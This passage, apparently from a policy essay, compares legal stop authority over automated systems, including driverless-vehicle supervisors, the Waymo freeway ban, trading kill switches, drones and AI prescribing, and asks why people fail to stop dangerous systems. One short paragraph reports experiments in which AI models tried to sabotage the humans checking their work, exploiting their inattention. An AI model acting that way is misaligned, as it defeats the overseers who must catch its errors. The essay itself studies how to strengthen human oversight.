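It is unclear whether "other persons" includes patients, because the directive is about safety at work. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a British appeal tribunal read similar wording broadly. A chef had refused to cook chicken he considered unfit to eat, and the tribunal held that the law could protect someone who acted to prevent danger to the public. Courts in EU countries don't have to follow that decision, but it shows that a worker safety law can extend to customers.

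Article 8(5) still falls short of stop authority because it protects the nurse only when she cannot reach her superior. If she reaches her manager and he tells her to leave the system on, she loses that protection, even though she needs it at least as much when his decision is wrong.

### When the danger is to the public

The offshore rules show that lawmakers can extend stop authority beyond dangers to workers. They cover significant environmental harm, and the Federal Register also mentions danger to the public. California's refinery standard similarly lets the operator in charge act on a process safety hazard. It would be easy to cover danger to patients or road users as well, but harder to decide when a stop is justified.

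If the workers at Whirlpool had refused needlessly, the company would have lost a few hours of maintenance work, but needlessly stopping an AI triage system could delay treatment for someone who is seriously ill. Before stopping a system, an AI operator should therefore have reason to believe that people will be safer with it off, not just that it is dangerous.

The danger may also be harder to see with an AI system. Deemer and Cornwell knew that the screen had given way under a colleague. A nurse can recognize a dangerous ranking when a patient is struggling to breathe, but she probably can't tell that the system slightly underestimates pain in one group of patients. That error shows up only in months of records. It calls for a report and an investigation, and there is usually time for both.

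None of the stop powers described here clearly covers harm to rights, which a high-risk AI system can cause without physically endangering anyone. A court official who believes that a risk-scoring tool is unfairly keeping people in jail could not rely on a rule about death or serious injury. For such systems, briefly suspending the score in the affected cases might be enough, as long as a judge could decide those cases without it.

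Employers may also suspect the motives of people who stop AI systems. Whirlpool argued that Congress had not wanted to let workers walk off the job, because they might do so to intimidate or harass their employer. Employers could be more suspicious if staff believe the system will replace them. But a nurse who stops the system to save her job would have to explain her reasons in writing, as Swedish representatives do on the union's form, and an inspector could compare those reasons with the hospital's records. Requiring a manager's consent instead would give the final decision to someone who may benefit from keeping the system on.

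Such an inspector would have to be available quickly. Sweden's regulator can resolve some disputes by phone, but an AI regulator might need to examine a model it has never seen. If the triage system had to stay off until the regulator finished, one mistaken stop by a nurse could leave the hospital without it for weeks. A better rule might let the nurse's stop last until the next morning, when a physician and a technician who don't report to the same manager could decide together whether to restart the system. The nurse should be protected from discipline whether or not they agree with her.

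## Which automated systems already have a qualified human who can halt them?

Germany comes closest to requiring a licensed AI operator, because it allows driverless vehicles on public roads only if a qualified person can switch off the automation at any time. US drone pilots need a certificate, people who design trading algorithms for American brokers must pass an exam, and in Utah a physician checks the prescriptions that an AI system writes. Most people in these roles can halt only one vehicle, flight or prescription at a time. Some newer rules license a company instead and let it decide which employee may stop the system.

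### Germany's technical supervisor

Since 2021, the German Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in officially approved areas. Each vehicle needs a "technical supervisor", whom the act defines as the natural person who can deactivate it during operation and approve maneuvers. The supervisor can work from a control room and doesn't have to watch the road continuously. For example, if a parked truck blocks the lane and the vehicle can't pass without crossing a solid line, it stops and proposes a maneuver, which the supervisor approves or rejects.

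The supervisor must deactivate the vehicle without delay when its systems signal that this is necessary, but may also do so at any other time. The vehicle then enters a "minimal-risk state", which normally means stopping in the safest available place with its hazard lights on. The Bundestag amended the bill to let passengers deactivate the vehicle too, and to require the vehicle to reach the minimal-risk state by itself if it loses its radio connection.

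Germany's ordinance on driverless vehicles, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), requires a supervisor to have a degree or a state technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical, electrical or automotive engineering. They must also complete the manufacturer's training, hold a driver's license for that class of vehicle, and submit a criminal-record certificate. Anyone with more than three penalty points on their driving record is ineligible.

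The supervisor can use assistants if the vehicle's keeper, normally the company that runs it, agrees. Assistants need three years' experience in transport or automotive work but no degree. At least once a year, they must train with the manufacturer and pass a practical exam that includes simulated breakdowns. The ordinance doesn't require the supervisor to repeat the training every year, so the assistants may be more practised than the supervisor.

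The supervisor also has the authority to restart the vehicle. Before ending a minimal-risk state, they must investigate what triggered it and whether it was necessary, and record the result. If a defect caused the stop, someone must drive the vehicle manually until the defect is permanently fixed. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, the company must move it off the road immediately, and the supervisor investigates afterward using the stored data. A hospital could similarly put patients in a safe sequence before investigating why its triage system failed.

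No German agency examines supervisors or issues them a personal license. The authority that approves the operating area checks their documents, and the vehicle's keeper must report any change of staff without delay. The authority must revoke its approval if the company no longer has qualified staff or can no longer guarantee that someone can deactivate the vehicle. A supervisor's qualifications are partly a condition of the company's permit, as a Qualified Person's are in drug manufacturing.

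The German technology industry association Bitkom wants to loosen these rules. Its *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) argues that a company should be able to serve as technical supervisor, with employees doing the work on its behalf, and that a general engineering degree is poor evidence that someone can deal safely with a particular driving system. The second point is convincing, since the assistants' practical exam seems a much better test. But Germany could drop the degree and still require a named person. The ordinance's requirements for supervisors don't limit how many vehicles one person may cover, so the law already leaves room for larger fleets.

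### Japan and the United Kingdom

Japan also requires a person but asks much less of them. Its Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless services since April 2023 under permits from prefectural public safety commissions, which oversee the police. The company must appoint and train a supervisor, who rides in the vehicle or monitors it remotely. One person can monitor several vehicles. The supervisor doesn't need a driver's license because the law doesn't treat the job as driving. The commission can suspend or revoke the company's permit.

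Japanese law requires remote supervisors to end an automated run immediately if they notice that the monitoring equipment isn't working properly, even if the vehicle seems to be driving well. A similar rule would suit the nurse. If the screen showing how the triage system ranked patients froze, she would turn the system off without having to prove that any ranking was wrong.

The UK has chosen to license companies. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle that travels with nobody on board responsible for driving needs a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator". The operator, normally a company, must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The Act leaves the qualifications of control-room staff, and the number of vehicles each may watch, to regulations and license conditions. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

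The British Act makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold it, and senior managers can also be liable. This holds executives responsible for what they tell the regulator, but it doesn't give an employee who sees a bus heading for a flooded underpass the authority to stop it.

### Waymo's freeway ban

*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), describes rules that the agency finalized in April 2026 for autonomous vehicle companies and their remote staff. The rules set standards for remote drivers and remote assistants, including licensing qualifications, permits and training. A remote driver controls the vehicle from elsewhere, while a remote assistant gives it information or advice and the automated system continues to drive. The DMV can also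 restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or the weather conditions in which its vehicles may run.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, relies mainly on remote assistants who respond when a car requests help. This works poorly when a car doesn't detect a problem, because it is then unlikely to send a request. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones once on April 11, 2026, and five times on April 19.

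Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on April 20. The company paused freeway rides in May, after more incidents, and filed a recall report in June. It began resuming the rides in Phoenix on July 29, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). So the company, rather than anyone at a remote desk, stopped freeway rides across the whole fleet, weeks after the first known error.

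Despite the repair, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. The next day, a Waymo tried to get around California Highway Patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 so that a crew could clear debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how the car edged toward an opening and hesitated, and the officers closed the gap with their vehicles. Neither that article nor the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) mentions a remote worker halting a car in either incident.

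On November 11, California's DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and changed the company's permit to bar them from every freeway in the state. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Its driverless service on city streets did not change.

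The officers halted one car within moments, while the DMV took six days from the first November incident to halt freeway driving across California. Waymo could act in every state at once, but it had already tried one pause and one repair. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the DMV noted that the November incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The DMV now also decides when freeway driving can resume in California, and the ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates that its fixes work.

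A German technical supervisor could have deactivated each car after learning where it was, and perhaps kept it from driving deeper into the work zone. But three cars entered the same closure, which suggests a fault in their shared software. To protect the workers, somebody needed the power to keep every Waymo off that stretch of road as soon as the first one entered the closure. A supervisor could reasonably hold that power for an hour or two while the company checked what had happened.

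The DMV stopped only Waymo's freeway driving, which removed the known hazard and left most of the service running. A broader halt might have made some passengers less safe by sending them back to ordinary cars, since Waymo calculates that its cars are involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That figure covers all its driverless miles, though, so it is weak evidence about the danger to a road crew inside a closed lane.

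### Trading algorithms

Stock markets automated earlier than roads, and their regulators have put duties on both designers and supervisors. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates American brokerage firms under government supervision. Since January 2017, it has required anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy to register, along with anyone who supervises that work day to day. They have to pass the securities trader exam, and FINRA can suspend or bar them, so the registration works as a license.

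FINRA's requirement mainly ensures that at least one person close to the code knows what market manipulation is and could lose their career over it. It doesn't cover every programmer on the team, and the exam is mostly about markets and trading rules. The requirement gives nobody a new power to halt an algorithm and doesn't limit how many algorithms one person may oversee. For AI, it is a precedent for licensing some of the engineers.

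The EU has focused on ensuring that algorithmic trading can be stopped. Since January 2018, its rules have required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. The trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk-control function must both monitor it in real time, and alerts must reach them within five seconds of the event. Compliance staff must have either direct access to the kill function or constant contact with someone who does.

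There is no state exam for the people who run a trading firm's algorithms. The firm must employ enough staff with the necessary skills, and a person designated by senior management must authorize each new algorithm or substantial update before it goes live. National financial regulators supervise the firm. Exchanges must also have a kill function, so they can cut off a firm whose own staff are slow or unreachable.

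Of the arrangements discussed here, the EU's kill function comes closest to a stop for a whole fleet, because one action can cancel all of a firm's pending orders. It still can't undo completed trades, like those that cost the American firm Knight Capital about $460 million in 2012. Similarly, if the triage system had already sent a man with chest pain back to the waiting room, turning it off would not get him to a doctor.

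A hospital could copy the two lines of monitoring fairly cheaply. The nurse could watch individual rankings while someone in another department watched the overall numbers, such as how many patients got sicker while waiting, and either of them could turn the system off.

### Drones

A commercial drone pilot in the United States needs a remote pilot certificate from the FAA. Applicants must be at least 16 and pass a written test and a security check, but they don't take a flying test. Certificate holders must complete refresher training every two years. The certificate holder in charge has final authority over the flight and may not continue it after learning that the drone is no longer safe to fly. Without a waiver, a pilot can fly only one drone at a time and must keep it within sight.

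These rules don't suit a company that wants fifty drones delivering packages across a city. In August 2025, the FAA proposed separate rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight. The company would need an FAA permit or certificate, but the people involved would not need a pilot's certificate. It would appoint an operations supervisor responsible for the safety of all its flights, and flight coordinators who monitor the aircraft and can intervene. One coordinator could oversee several highly automated drones, and the company would be responsible for training its coordinators.

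The proposal therefore replaces the individual license with duties on the company, as the UK has done for driverless vehicles. A human can still intervene, but that person's professional standing depends on the employer. A remote pilot or airline captain who loses her job over a canceled flight keeps her certificate, while a flight coordinator who grounded a fleet would have no credential of her own to take to another company.

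The original certificate, however, relied on a written test, which shows that a pilot knows the airspace rules but gives little assurance that they could manage a dozen drones when the network fails. The FAA can examine a company's training, staffing and maintenance together, and those probably matter more when software does most of the flying.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose from a short list of topical treatments. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, the physician reviews the AI's decisions afterward. After that, the physician checks only a weekly sample.

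The physician who supervises this AI system holds a state medical license but has less power over prescriptions as the service grows. For the first 100 patients, the physician can veto each prescription. From the 101st patient on, the review can catch and correct a mistake, but the patient may already have started the treatment. In the last stage, no physician will review most patients' prescriptions. None of these stages by itself gives the physician authority to shut down the whole service. The company or the state would have to grant that separately.

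If the physician found no serious error among the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 percent. After 500 prescriptions without a serious error, it could still be as high as about 0.6 percent. A rate of 0.6 percent may be acceptable for acne cream, but it would be far too high for emergency triage, where a busy department might see 500 patients in a few days and one serious error could be fatal.

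It is also odd to loosen oversight after a fixed number of patients, because an update to the model could make the earlier checks obsolete. The state could return the service to full approval after every significant update, or whenever the physician's weekly sample included a serious mistake. A bad result would then slow the service down automatically, without the physician having to persuade the company first.

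| System | Who qualifies | What the person can halt | Systems per person | Who oversees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **German driverless vehicles** | Engineer or technician with manufacturer's training | A vehicle they supervise | No limit in the supervisor rules | Road authorities, through the company's permits |
| **Japanese driverless services** | Supervisor trained by the company | A vehicle they monitor | Can be several | Prefectural public safety commission |
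| **UK driverless vehicles** | The licensed company | Depends on the company and its license | Left to regulations and the license | Government licensing authority |
| **California robotaxis** | Remote staff who meet state standards | Depends on the role: drivers control the car, assistants advise it | Waymo's assistants serve a shared fleet | DMV, through the company's permits |
| **US trading algorithms** | Designers and their supervisors, by exam | No specific stop authority | No limit | FINRA |
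| **EU trading algorithms** | Staff the firm considers skilled enough | Any or all of the firm's pending orders | No limit, but enough staff | National financial regulators |
| **US drones within sight** | Certified remote pilot | Their own flight | One without a waiver | FAA |
| **US long-range drones, as proposed** | Coordinator trained by the company | The flights they monitor | Can be several | FAA, through the company's permit |
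| **Utah acne prescriptions** | Licensed physician | Each prescription at first, then none before it is issued | All of the first 500 patients, then a sample | State of Utah |

### Does the license move to the company?

The British law and the FAA's proposal suggest that responsibility is shifting from individual operators to companies. Even Germany's 2021 act assigns responsibility mainly to vehicle keepers instead of drivers, and seems aimed at commercial keepers, according to Kleemann and Arzt (2021) in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*. Rodriguez (2026) reported in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that California's police can now cite a company for a moving violation when nobody is driving. When the state acted against Cruise, the company lost its permits.

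One reason for this shift is that automated systems fail differently from people. Lohn pointed out in 2020 that the diversity of human operators makes it less likely that they will all make the same mistake, but also makes it too expensive to test each of them in depth. Copies of one AI system can all fail together, but very thorough testing is worthwhile because the results apply to every copy. Only the company can do most of that testing or fix a fault in every copy, so it makes sense for the regulator to place the main duty on the company.

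The Cicero Institute, an American policy group, has written a model state law that would license companies to diagnose and prescribe through AI with no human supervising each case. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) explains that each company would name a physician as medical director, but this physician would not automatically be professionally liable for the AI's outputs. If the state didn't decide on an application within 90 days, the company would get a provisional license based on its own sworn statement. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026.

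The American Medical Association disagrees with that approach. In October 2026, it proposed that an AI system be authorized for a defined clinical function and that physicians answer for the judgment they can meaningfully exercise. Nonalgorithmic adds that a physician's license binds a person the board can examine, discipline and ask to explain a decision. A board can fine a company or take away its license, but it may struggle to find anyone there who made the decision.

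Other evidence counts against the idea that licensing is simply moving from individuals to companies. FINRA extended its exam to algorithm designers after computers had taken over much of the trading, so automation led to more individual licensing. California added standards for remote staff in 2026 while tightening its rules for companies. Germany amended its ordinance in May 2026 and still requires a natural person, despite the industry's complaint. Two of these rules cover people who supervise machines they don't directly control, a job that hardly existed when lawmakers designed the driver's license.

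Responsibility for how the machine normally behaves seems to be moving to companies, for good reason, but stop authority doesn't have to move with it. A company can hold a permit, but someone on its staff still has to notice that three cars are in a construction zone and decide what to do. If the law leaves that person's powers entirely to the employer, the person may have to ask permission just when the company has the most to lose from a halt.

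Germany's rule is one way to combine the two. The company holds the permits but can't keep them without a qualified person who can deactivate the vehicle. A similar rule for the triage system would make the hospital responsible for the system's safety and let it run the system only while a trained overseer with a working stop control was on duty. The hospital would have a strong reason to train enough nurses for the night shift. It would also have less reason to dismiss a nurse who had used the control, because it would have to train a replacement before the system could run on her shifts again.

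## Do people use the power to stop when they have it?

People who have the power to stop often don't use it. When a landing approach goes wrong, airline procedures require the crew to break it off, but about 97 percent of crews in that position land anyway. Employees who see someone do something unsafe step in about two times out of five, although nearly all of them have a company policy that lets them stop the work. In roughly 80 percent of the AI incidents that Perez analyzed, nothing stopped the system, though often because the legal authority or technical means to stop it was missing. But repair crews at one water utility stopped jobs on more than half the days a researcher spent with them, and they considered it an ordinary part of the work.

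### Landing from a bad approach

An approach is unstable if the aircraft is still too fast, too high or otherwise outside the airline's limits below a set height. The crew must then go around, which means climbing away and trying again. About 4 percent of approaches are unstable, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports that crews go around in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches. So out of 10,000 approaches, roughly 400 should end in a go-around and about 12 do. The 3 percent figure comes from studies published around 2011, and the rate may have changed since.

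To find out why crews carry on, the project surveyed 2,340 pilots from around the world. Some had recently landed from an unstable approach and had also recently gone around. The researchers randomly chose which event each of these pilots would describe, which made the circumstances easier to compare. They also presented imaginary approaches with different winds and runway conditions, and asked pilots how far the aircraft would have to stray before they would go around.

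Pilots considered the official limits unrealistic and underestimated the risks of continuing. Their managers seemed to care even less. Of the 880 people who opened a separate survey for managers, only 164 finished it, which the researchers took as a first sign of disengagement. This is weak evidence by itself, since busy people leave surveys unfinished for many reasons, but the project also found that the industry as a whole accepted the non-compliance.

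The pilots may be partly right about the limits. Crews reported that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. If crews had gone around in all 400 cases, about 40 might have had such an outcome. Blajev and Curtis concede that some existing guidance may encourage go-arounds when the risk of landing is very low. They still estimate that a decision to go around could prevent about half of all accidents, although they call the studies behind that estimate somewhat subjective.

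Most of the recommendations concern what happens before and after the pilot decides whether to abandon a landing. Automatic cockpit warnings could be the most effective measure, because they leave the pilot less to judge alone. Managers should also follow up every landing from an unstable approach, without punishing the crew. A hospital could copy this by reviewing every night when its triage system met the threshold for a halt but was left running. People in most safety programs are asked to explain why they stopped, but asking why they didn't would show the hospital whether its staff were ignoring a good threshold or had been given a bad one.

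### The escalator at Davis station

Anyone can press the stop button on an escalator, without a license, training or rank. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The machinery caught his clothing and tightened his shirt around his throat. About 12 people walked past him before someone called 911 after roughly 18 minutes, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. None of them pressed the marked red button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, more than twenty minutes after the fall, and McCluskey died ten days later.

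Two of the people who passed tried briefly to pull him free, so indifference can't be the whole explanation. They may not have noticed the button, or may not have known they were allowed to use it. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* reported that, after the death, the transit authority told the public that anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency. The authority also ran a campaign to remind riders.

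In July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. This time the rider ahead of her hit the emergency stop, and she escaped with a hand injury (WHDH, 2026). Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. Two incidents can't prove that the campaign worked. The second rider had someone directly in front of her, and many passengers must have heard about the earlier death. But nobody had changed the button or the rules about who could press it, so the faster response probably had something to do with what people knew.

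Davis station is also an extreme case. Perez cites a study of security-camera footage from several countries in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. Breaking up a fight takes more courage than pressing a button, but people already know how to do it. The nurse supervising the triage system may have seen her stop control only once, on a training slide. Pressing it in a drill every few months would probably prepare her better than another paragraph in the staff handbook.

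### Twenty gas alarms

The drilling crew on the *Deepwater Horizon* had stop-work authority before regulators required it. BTW Media reports that personnel of Transocean, which owned the rig and employed the crew, could stop work. The well blew out on April 20, 2010. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) records 11 deaths and 17 injuries, and lists human factors and safety culture among the key issues.

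gCaptain's *CSB Animation Details Deepwater Horizon Blowout* reports investigation findings that the crew's failure to stop work after multiple hazards and warnings contributed to the blowout. It also reports that the officers responsible for keeping the rig in position received 20 highest-level gas alarms but did not tell the engine room crew to start the emergency shutdown.

Several people could have stopped the job, which may partly explain why nobody did. BP had its own well-site leaders on the rig, and a court later quoted testimony that BP's leader had the final say on a crucial pressure test. BP's engineers onshore could have asked for more checks or changed the plan. A driller with doubts could therefore assume that someone with more information had already judged the well safe. OpenAI's three on-call teams could make the same assumption about one another.

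Investigators of a disaster also know how it ended. The crew had probably seen odd readings and nuisance alarms on other wells where nothing went wrong, and nobody counts how often stopping there would have been unnecessary. A crew that stopped for every ambiguous warning would have drilled very little, which makes the earlier decisions easier to understand but doesn't excuse ignoring 20 alarms at the highest level.

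### Why workers keep quiet

The most widely quoted figures on ordinary workplaces come from the RAD Group, an American safety training firm that surveyed more than 2,600 employees. EHS Today's *A Study of Safety Intervention* reports that 97 percent said their company had a policy allowing them to stop unsafe work. But *Study* (Ragain, Ragain and colleagues, 2011) found that employees intervened in only two of every five unsafe acts they observed. Many said they had kept quiet because they didn't believe they could intervene effectively.

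People reported their own behavior, and the firm sells training in how to intervene. An "unsafe act" might also be as minor as a missing pair of gloves, so the rate could be much higher when a life is at stake. But the gap between 97 percent and 40 percent is too large for the survey alone to explain. According to the trade magazine ISHN, Phillip Ragain, one of the researchers, argues that stop-work authority removes only the fear of formal punishment, not deadlines or the awkwardness of correcting a colleague.

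Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They concluded that whether people stop work depends on the circumstances as well as their willingness. Workers worried about how others would respond and whether anyone would find them credible, and job security mattered too. Formal policies helped because workers could cite them as the reason for stopping, which made the stop less personal.

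Hospitals have the same problem. In April 2026 the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses (AACN) announced the results of a survey of more than 3,500 clinicians and administrators, a follow-up to one from 2005. AACN's *Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation* (2026) describes silence among staff as a continuing threat to patients and an obstacle to getting the benefits of new technology such as AI. In a workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School listed oppressive hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative among the reasons people don't speak up.

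A triage nurse could easily have all of these fears. She would be standing in front of physicians and questioning, on the basis of a few cases, a product her hospital chose and paid for. If she is wrong, everyone in the department will know within minutes.

### Crews that stop almost every day

*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes a workplace where stopping was easy. Over three months, one of the researchers followed staff at a water utility, including six crews that repaired leaks and burst pipes. Plumbers who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half the jobs he observed. Two-person crews with an excavator handed jobs back more than once a week on average. New employees discussed with each other which jobs to give up, because they saw this as part of learning the trade.

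The crews rarely thought of these as safety decisions. They stopped because another crew had better equipment, because the job would outlast the shift, or because a repair would cut off water at dinner time. A dispatcher then sent someone else. Operators didn't have to convince anyone of their assessment, and they knew that colleagues who had stopped because of fatigue had not been punished.

Safety checklists had much less effect. The rules required crews to stop if they couldn't meet every item, but five of the six crews said some items were impossible. They carried on, reasoning that the next crew would face the same problem. The researcher saw a checklist requirement stop a job only once, when an operator found that a leak was inside a rail corridor, where he needed a railway observer. Waiting would make that job safer, and he called the dispatcher without opening the checklist.

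The study counts any job that a crew didn't finish as planned, so its rate isn't comparable to the 3 percent for pilots. Most of the stops caused little disruption, and nobody measured whether they prevented injuries. When stopping was harder, these crews behaved more like everyone else. They disliked leaving an open hole in the street, and they usually continued an urgent job if no other crew was free.

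Workers might be more willing to stop if they had another way to complete the job. Havinga and colleagues recommend giving them one that they can arrange themselves. They note that assertiveness training can make people more willing to challenge superiors during exercises, but that the wider training programs that include it have not been found to improve safety. The nurse, for example, might have a colleague who comes to rank patients by hand whenever she calls. Turning off the system would then be a way to get patients seen in the right order, and would feel less like accusing somebody of a mistake.

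On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who pulls the cord summons a team leader, and the line stops only if the two of them can't solve the problem before the car leaves the workstation. Pulling the cord is a request for help, which is much easier to make than a decision to stop the line. Similarly, a hospital could give its triage system a button that calls a physician. If nobody resolved the concern within ten minutes, the ranking would switch off automatically.

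### Watching a machine that is usually right

People can use a stop only if they notice that something is wrong, and automation makes this harder. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional association, summarizes decades of research in *The AI Danger In the Making*, drawing on a 2021 National Academies study. People who oversee automated systems often understand poorly what the system is doing. They perform worse when they need to intervene, their decisions are biased toward the system's output, and their manual skills decline. HFES cites this research to argue for limits on AI in defense and other critical work, but the research covers automation in general.

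At the National Academies workshop, David Bates of Harvard was concerned that people will watch AI less closely as it becomes more accurate. If a triage system misplaces one patient in 20, the nurse will see errors on every shift and learn what they look like. If it misplaces one in 2,000, she may work for weeks without seeing any. By then she has good reason to trust the system, and checking each patient feels like a waste of time. But that trust leaves her unprepared for an update that breaks the ranking.

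Some people make the opposite mistake and override a machine even when it is right, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. A supervisor with this tendency would use a stop control often, and most of those stops would do harm. A hospital therefore can't judge its overseers by how often they intervene.

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. According to Perez's summary, the review found that these policies make the use of algorithms seem legitimate by promising a human check that people can't perform. This finding seriously challenges any law that relies on a human overseer, including the EU AI Act. It applies most directly to officials who are supposed to catch individual errors in a stream of decisions. An operator with a stop control has a somewhat easier task, because she only needs to recognize that the system has gone badly wrong.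 But she also gets less practice, because a serious failure may happen only once in her career.

AI agents are harder to supervise. Perez describes experiments in which models tried to undermine the people checking their work. The models succeeded as much because the checkers became inattentive and trusting as because the models were skilled. The checkers knew their job was to catch sabotage, so people with other work to do would probably be less careful.

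A common safeguard is to have an AI agent ask a person for permission before it takes an important action. This gives the person a strong veto in principle, but if only one request in 1,000 is harmful and each approval takes a single click, clicking "yes" soon becomes a habit. The Qualified Person at a drug manufacturer must also give approval in advance, but she has a batch record to examine and may lose her position if she signs without reading it.

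A high approval rate might mean that the agent behaves well or that nobody reads the requests. Developers could tell the difference by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that any attentive person should refuse, much as airports show security staff images of fake weapons. Outsiders usually have little evidence either way. A 2025 review of thirty deployed agents, which Perez cites, found that most developers disclosed no internal safety testing and almost nothing about oversight or stop features.

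### What a stop costs the person who makes it

A simple model with invented numbers helps explain why sensible people leave a dangerous system on. Suppose that halting the triage system costs $200,000 in delays and extra staff, whether or not the danger is real, and prevents $20 million of harm if it is. If *p* is the chance that the danger is real, a halt prevents *p* × $20 million of harm on average, which exceeds $200,000 when *p* is above 1 percent. At 2 percent, the hospital and its patients would be better off with the system off, even though 49 out of 50 alarms will be false.

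The nurse has different incentives. Suppose she gets 1 unit of blame for a false alarm and 2 units for leaving a dangerous system on. If she halts the system, her expected blame is (1 − *p*) × 1, because she is blamed only if there was no danger. If she leaves it on, her expected blame is *p* × 2. Halting is better for her only when 2*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, so her threshold is 1/(1 + 2), or about 33 percent. When the probability of danger is between 1 and 33 percent, she protects herself by leaving on a system that she ought to halt. At 10 percent, for instance, leaving it on would cause an average of $2 million in harm, while halting it would cost $200,000.

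In general, if *a* is the blame for a false alarm and *b* is the blame for a missed danger, the threshold for stopping is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Legal protection lowers *a*, and the threat of losing a license raises *b*.

| Situation | Blame for a false alarm | Blame for a missed danger | She halts the system above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No protection, no license** | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| **License only** | 1 | 4 | 20% |
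| **Protection only** | 0.1 | 2 | 4.8% |
| **Protection and license** | 0.1 | 4 | 2.4% |
| **Protection and a very harsh penalty** | 0.1 | 40 | 0.25% |
| **Best for the hospital and patients** | | | 1% |

The threshold depends on the ratio between the blame for a missed danger and the blame for a false alarm. Protection has a larger effect than the license in this example because it cuts the blame for a false alarm to a tenth, while the license only doubles the blame for a missed danger. To match the 1 percent threshold that is best for everyone, a missed danger would have to bring 99 times as much blame as a false alarm. It is easier to get near that ratio by removing almost all the blame for false alarms than by inventing a punishment 99 times as bad as a reprimand.

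Real blame also depends on whether anyone finds out. A false alarm is obvious to the whole department, while a missed danger may look like bad luck or a colleague's mistake. If the hospital traces only half of missed dangers to the nurse's decision, the 2 in the first row falls to an average of 1 and her threshold rises to 50 percent. Sharing responsibility also raises the threshold. If three people each expect a third of the blame for doing nothing, but all of it for a false alarm, each waits until the chance of danger is 60 percent.

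This suggests a weakness in many corporate stop-work policies. Havinga and colleagues note that these policies often include a pledge that workers sign, which turns the permission to stop into a duty and lets the company hold them accountable after an accident. In the model, the pledge increases the blame for missing a danger but doesn't change the consequences of a false alarm, so the worker's threshold for stopping falls only to 20 percent.

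The model leaves out a lot. Nobody at Davis station was likely to face blame for pressing the button, and the water crews hardly thought about blame. The model also assumes that the nurse estimates the danger correctly. If the real chance is 10 percent but months of good rankings make it feel like 1 percent, even the table's best-protected nurse with an ordinary license will leave the system on. Drills and independent warnings might correct that estimate, but protection can't.

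### Stopping too often

A penalty can also be too harsh. In the fifth row of the table, the nurse loses 40 units for a missed danger, perhaps because the regulator ends the career of anyone who leaves a failing system on. She therefore halts the system whenever the chance of danger exceeds 0.25 percent. At 0.5 percent, each halt costs $200,000 and prevents an average of only $100,000 in harm. The nurse protects her license but leaves patients worse off, like a doctor who orders useless scans for fear of a lawsuit.

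Unnecessary stops can hurt people. An abrupt halt can throw riders down an escalator. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. In London, anyone who activates an emergency system without reasonable cause can be fined. This penalty makes sense for pranks, but applying it to honest mistakes would make people more reluctant to use the stop.

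A license could make operators more or less willing to stop a system, depending on what the regulator punishes. If it punishes only missed dangers, license holders will stop too often. If it also treats a false alarm as a sign of incompetence, they may be more reluctant to stop than someone with no license to lose. To avoid both problems, the regulator would have to judge whether each decision was reasonable given what the operator knew, and review cases where the operator did nothing as well as cases where the operator stopped the system.

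Hospitals would also need to be careful about rewards. Cristina Banks of Berkeley pointed out at the National Academies workshop that rewarding people for being accident-free can discourage them from reporting accidents. A bonus for the ward with the fewest halts would probably reduce halts without showing whether the system had become safer.

### When almost every alarm is false

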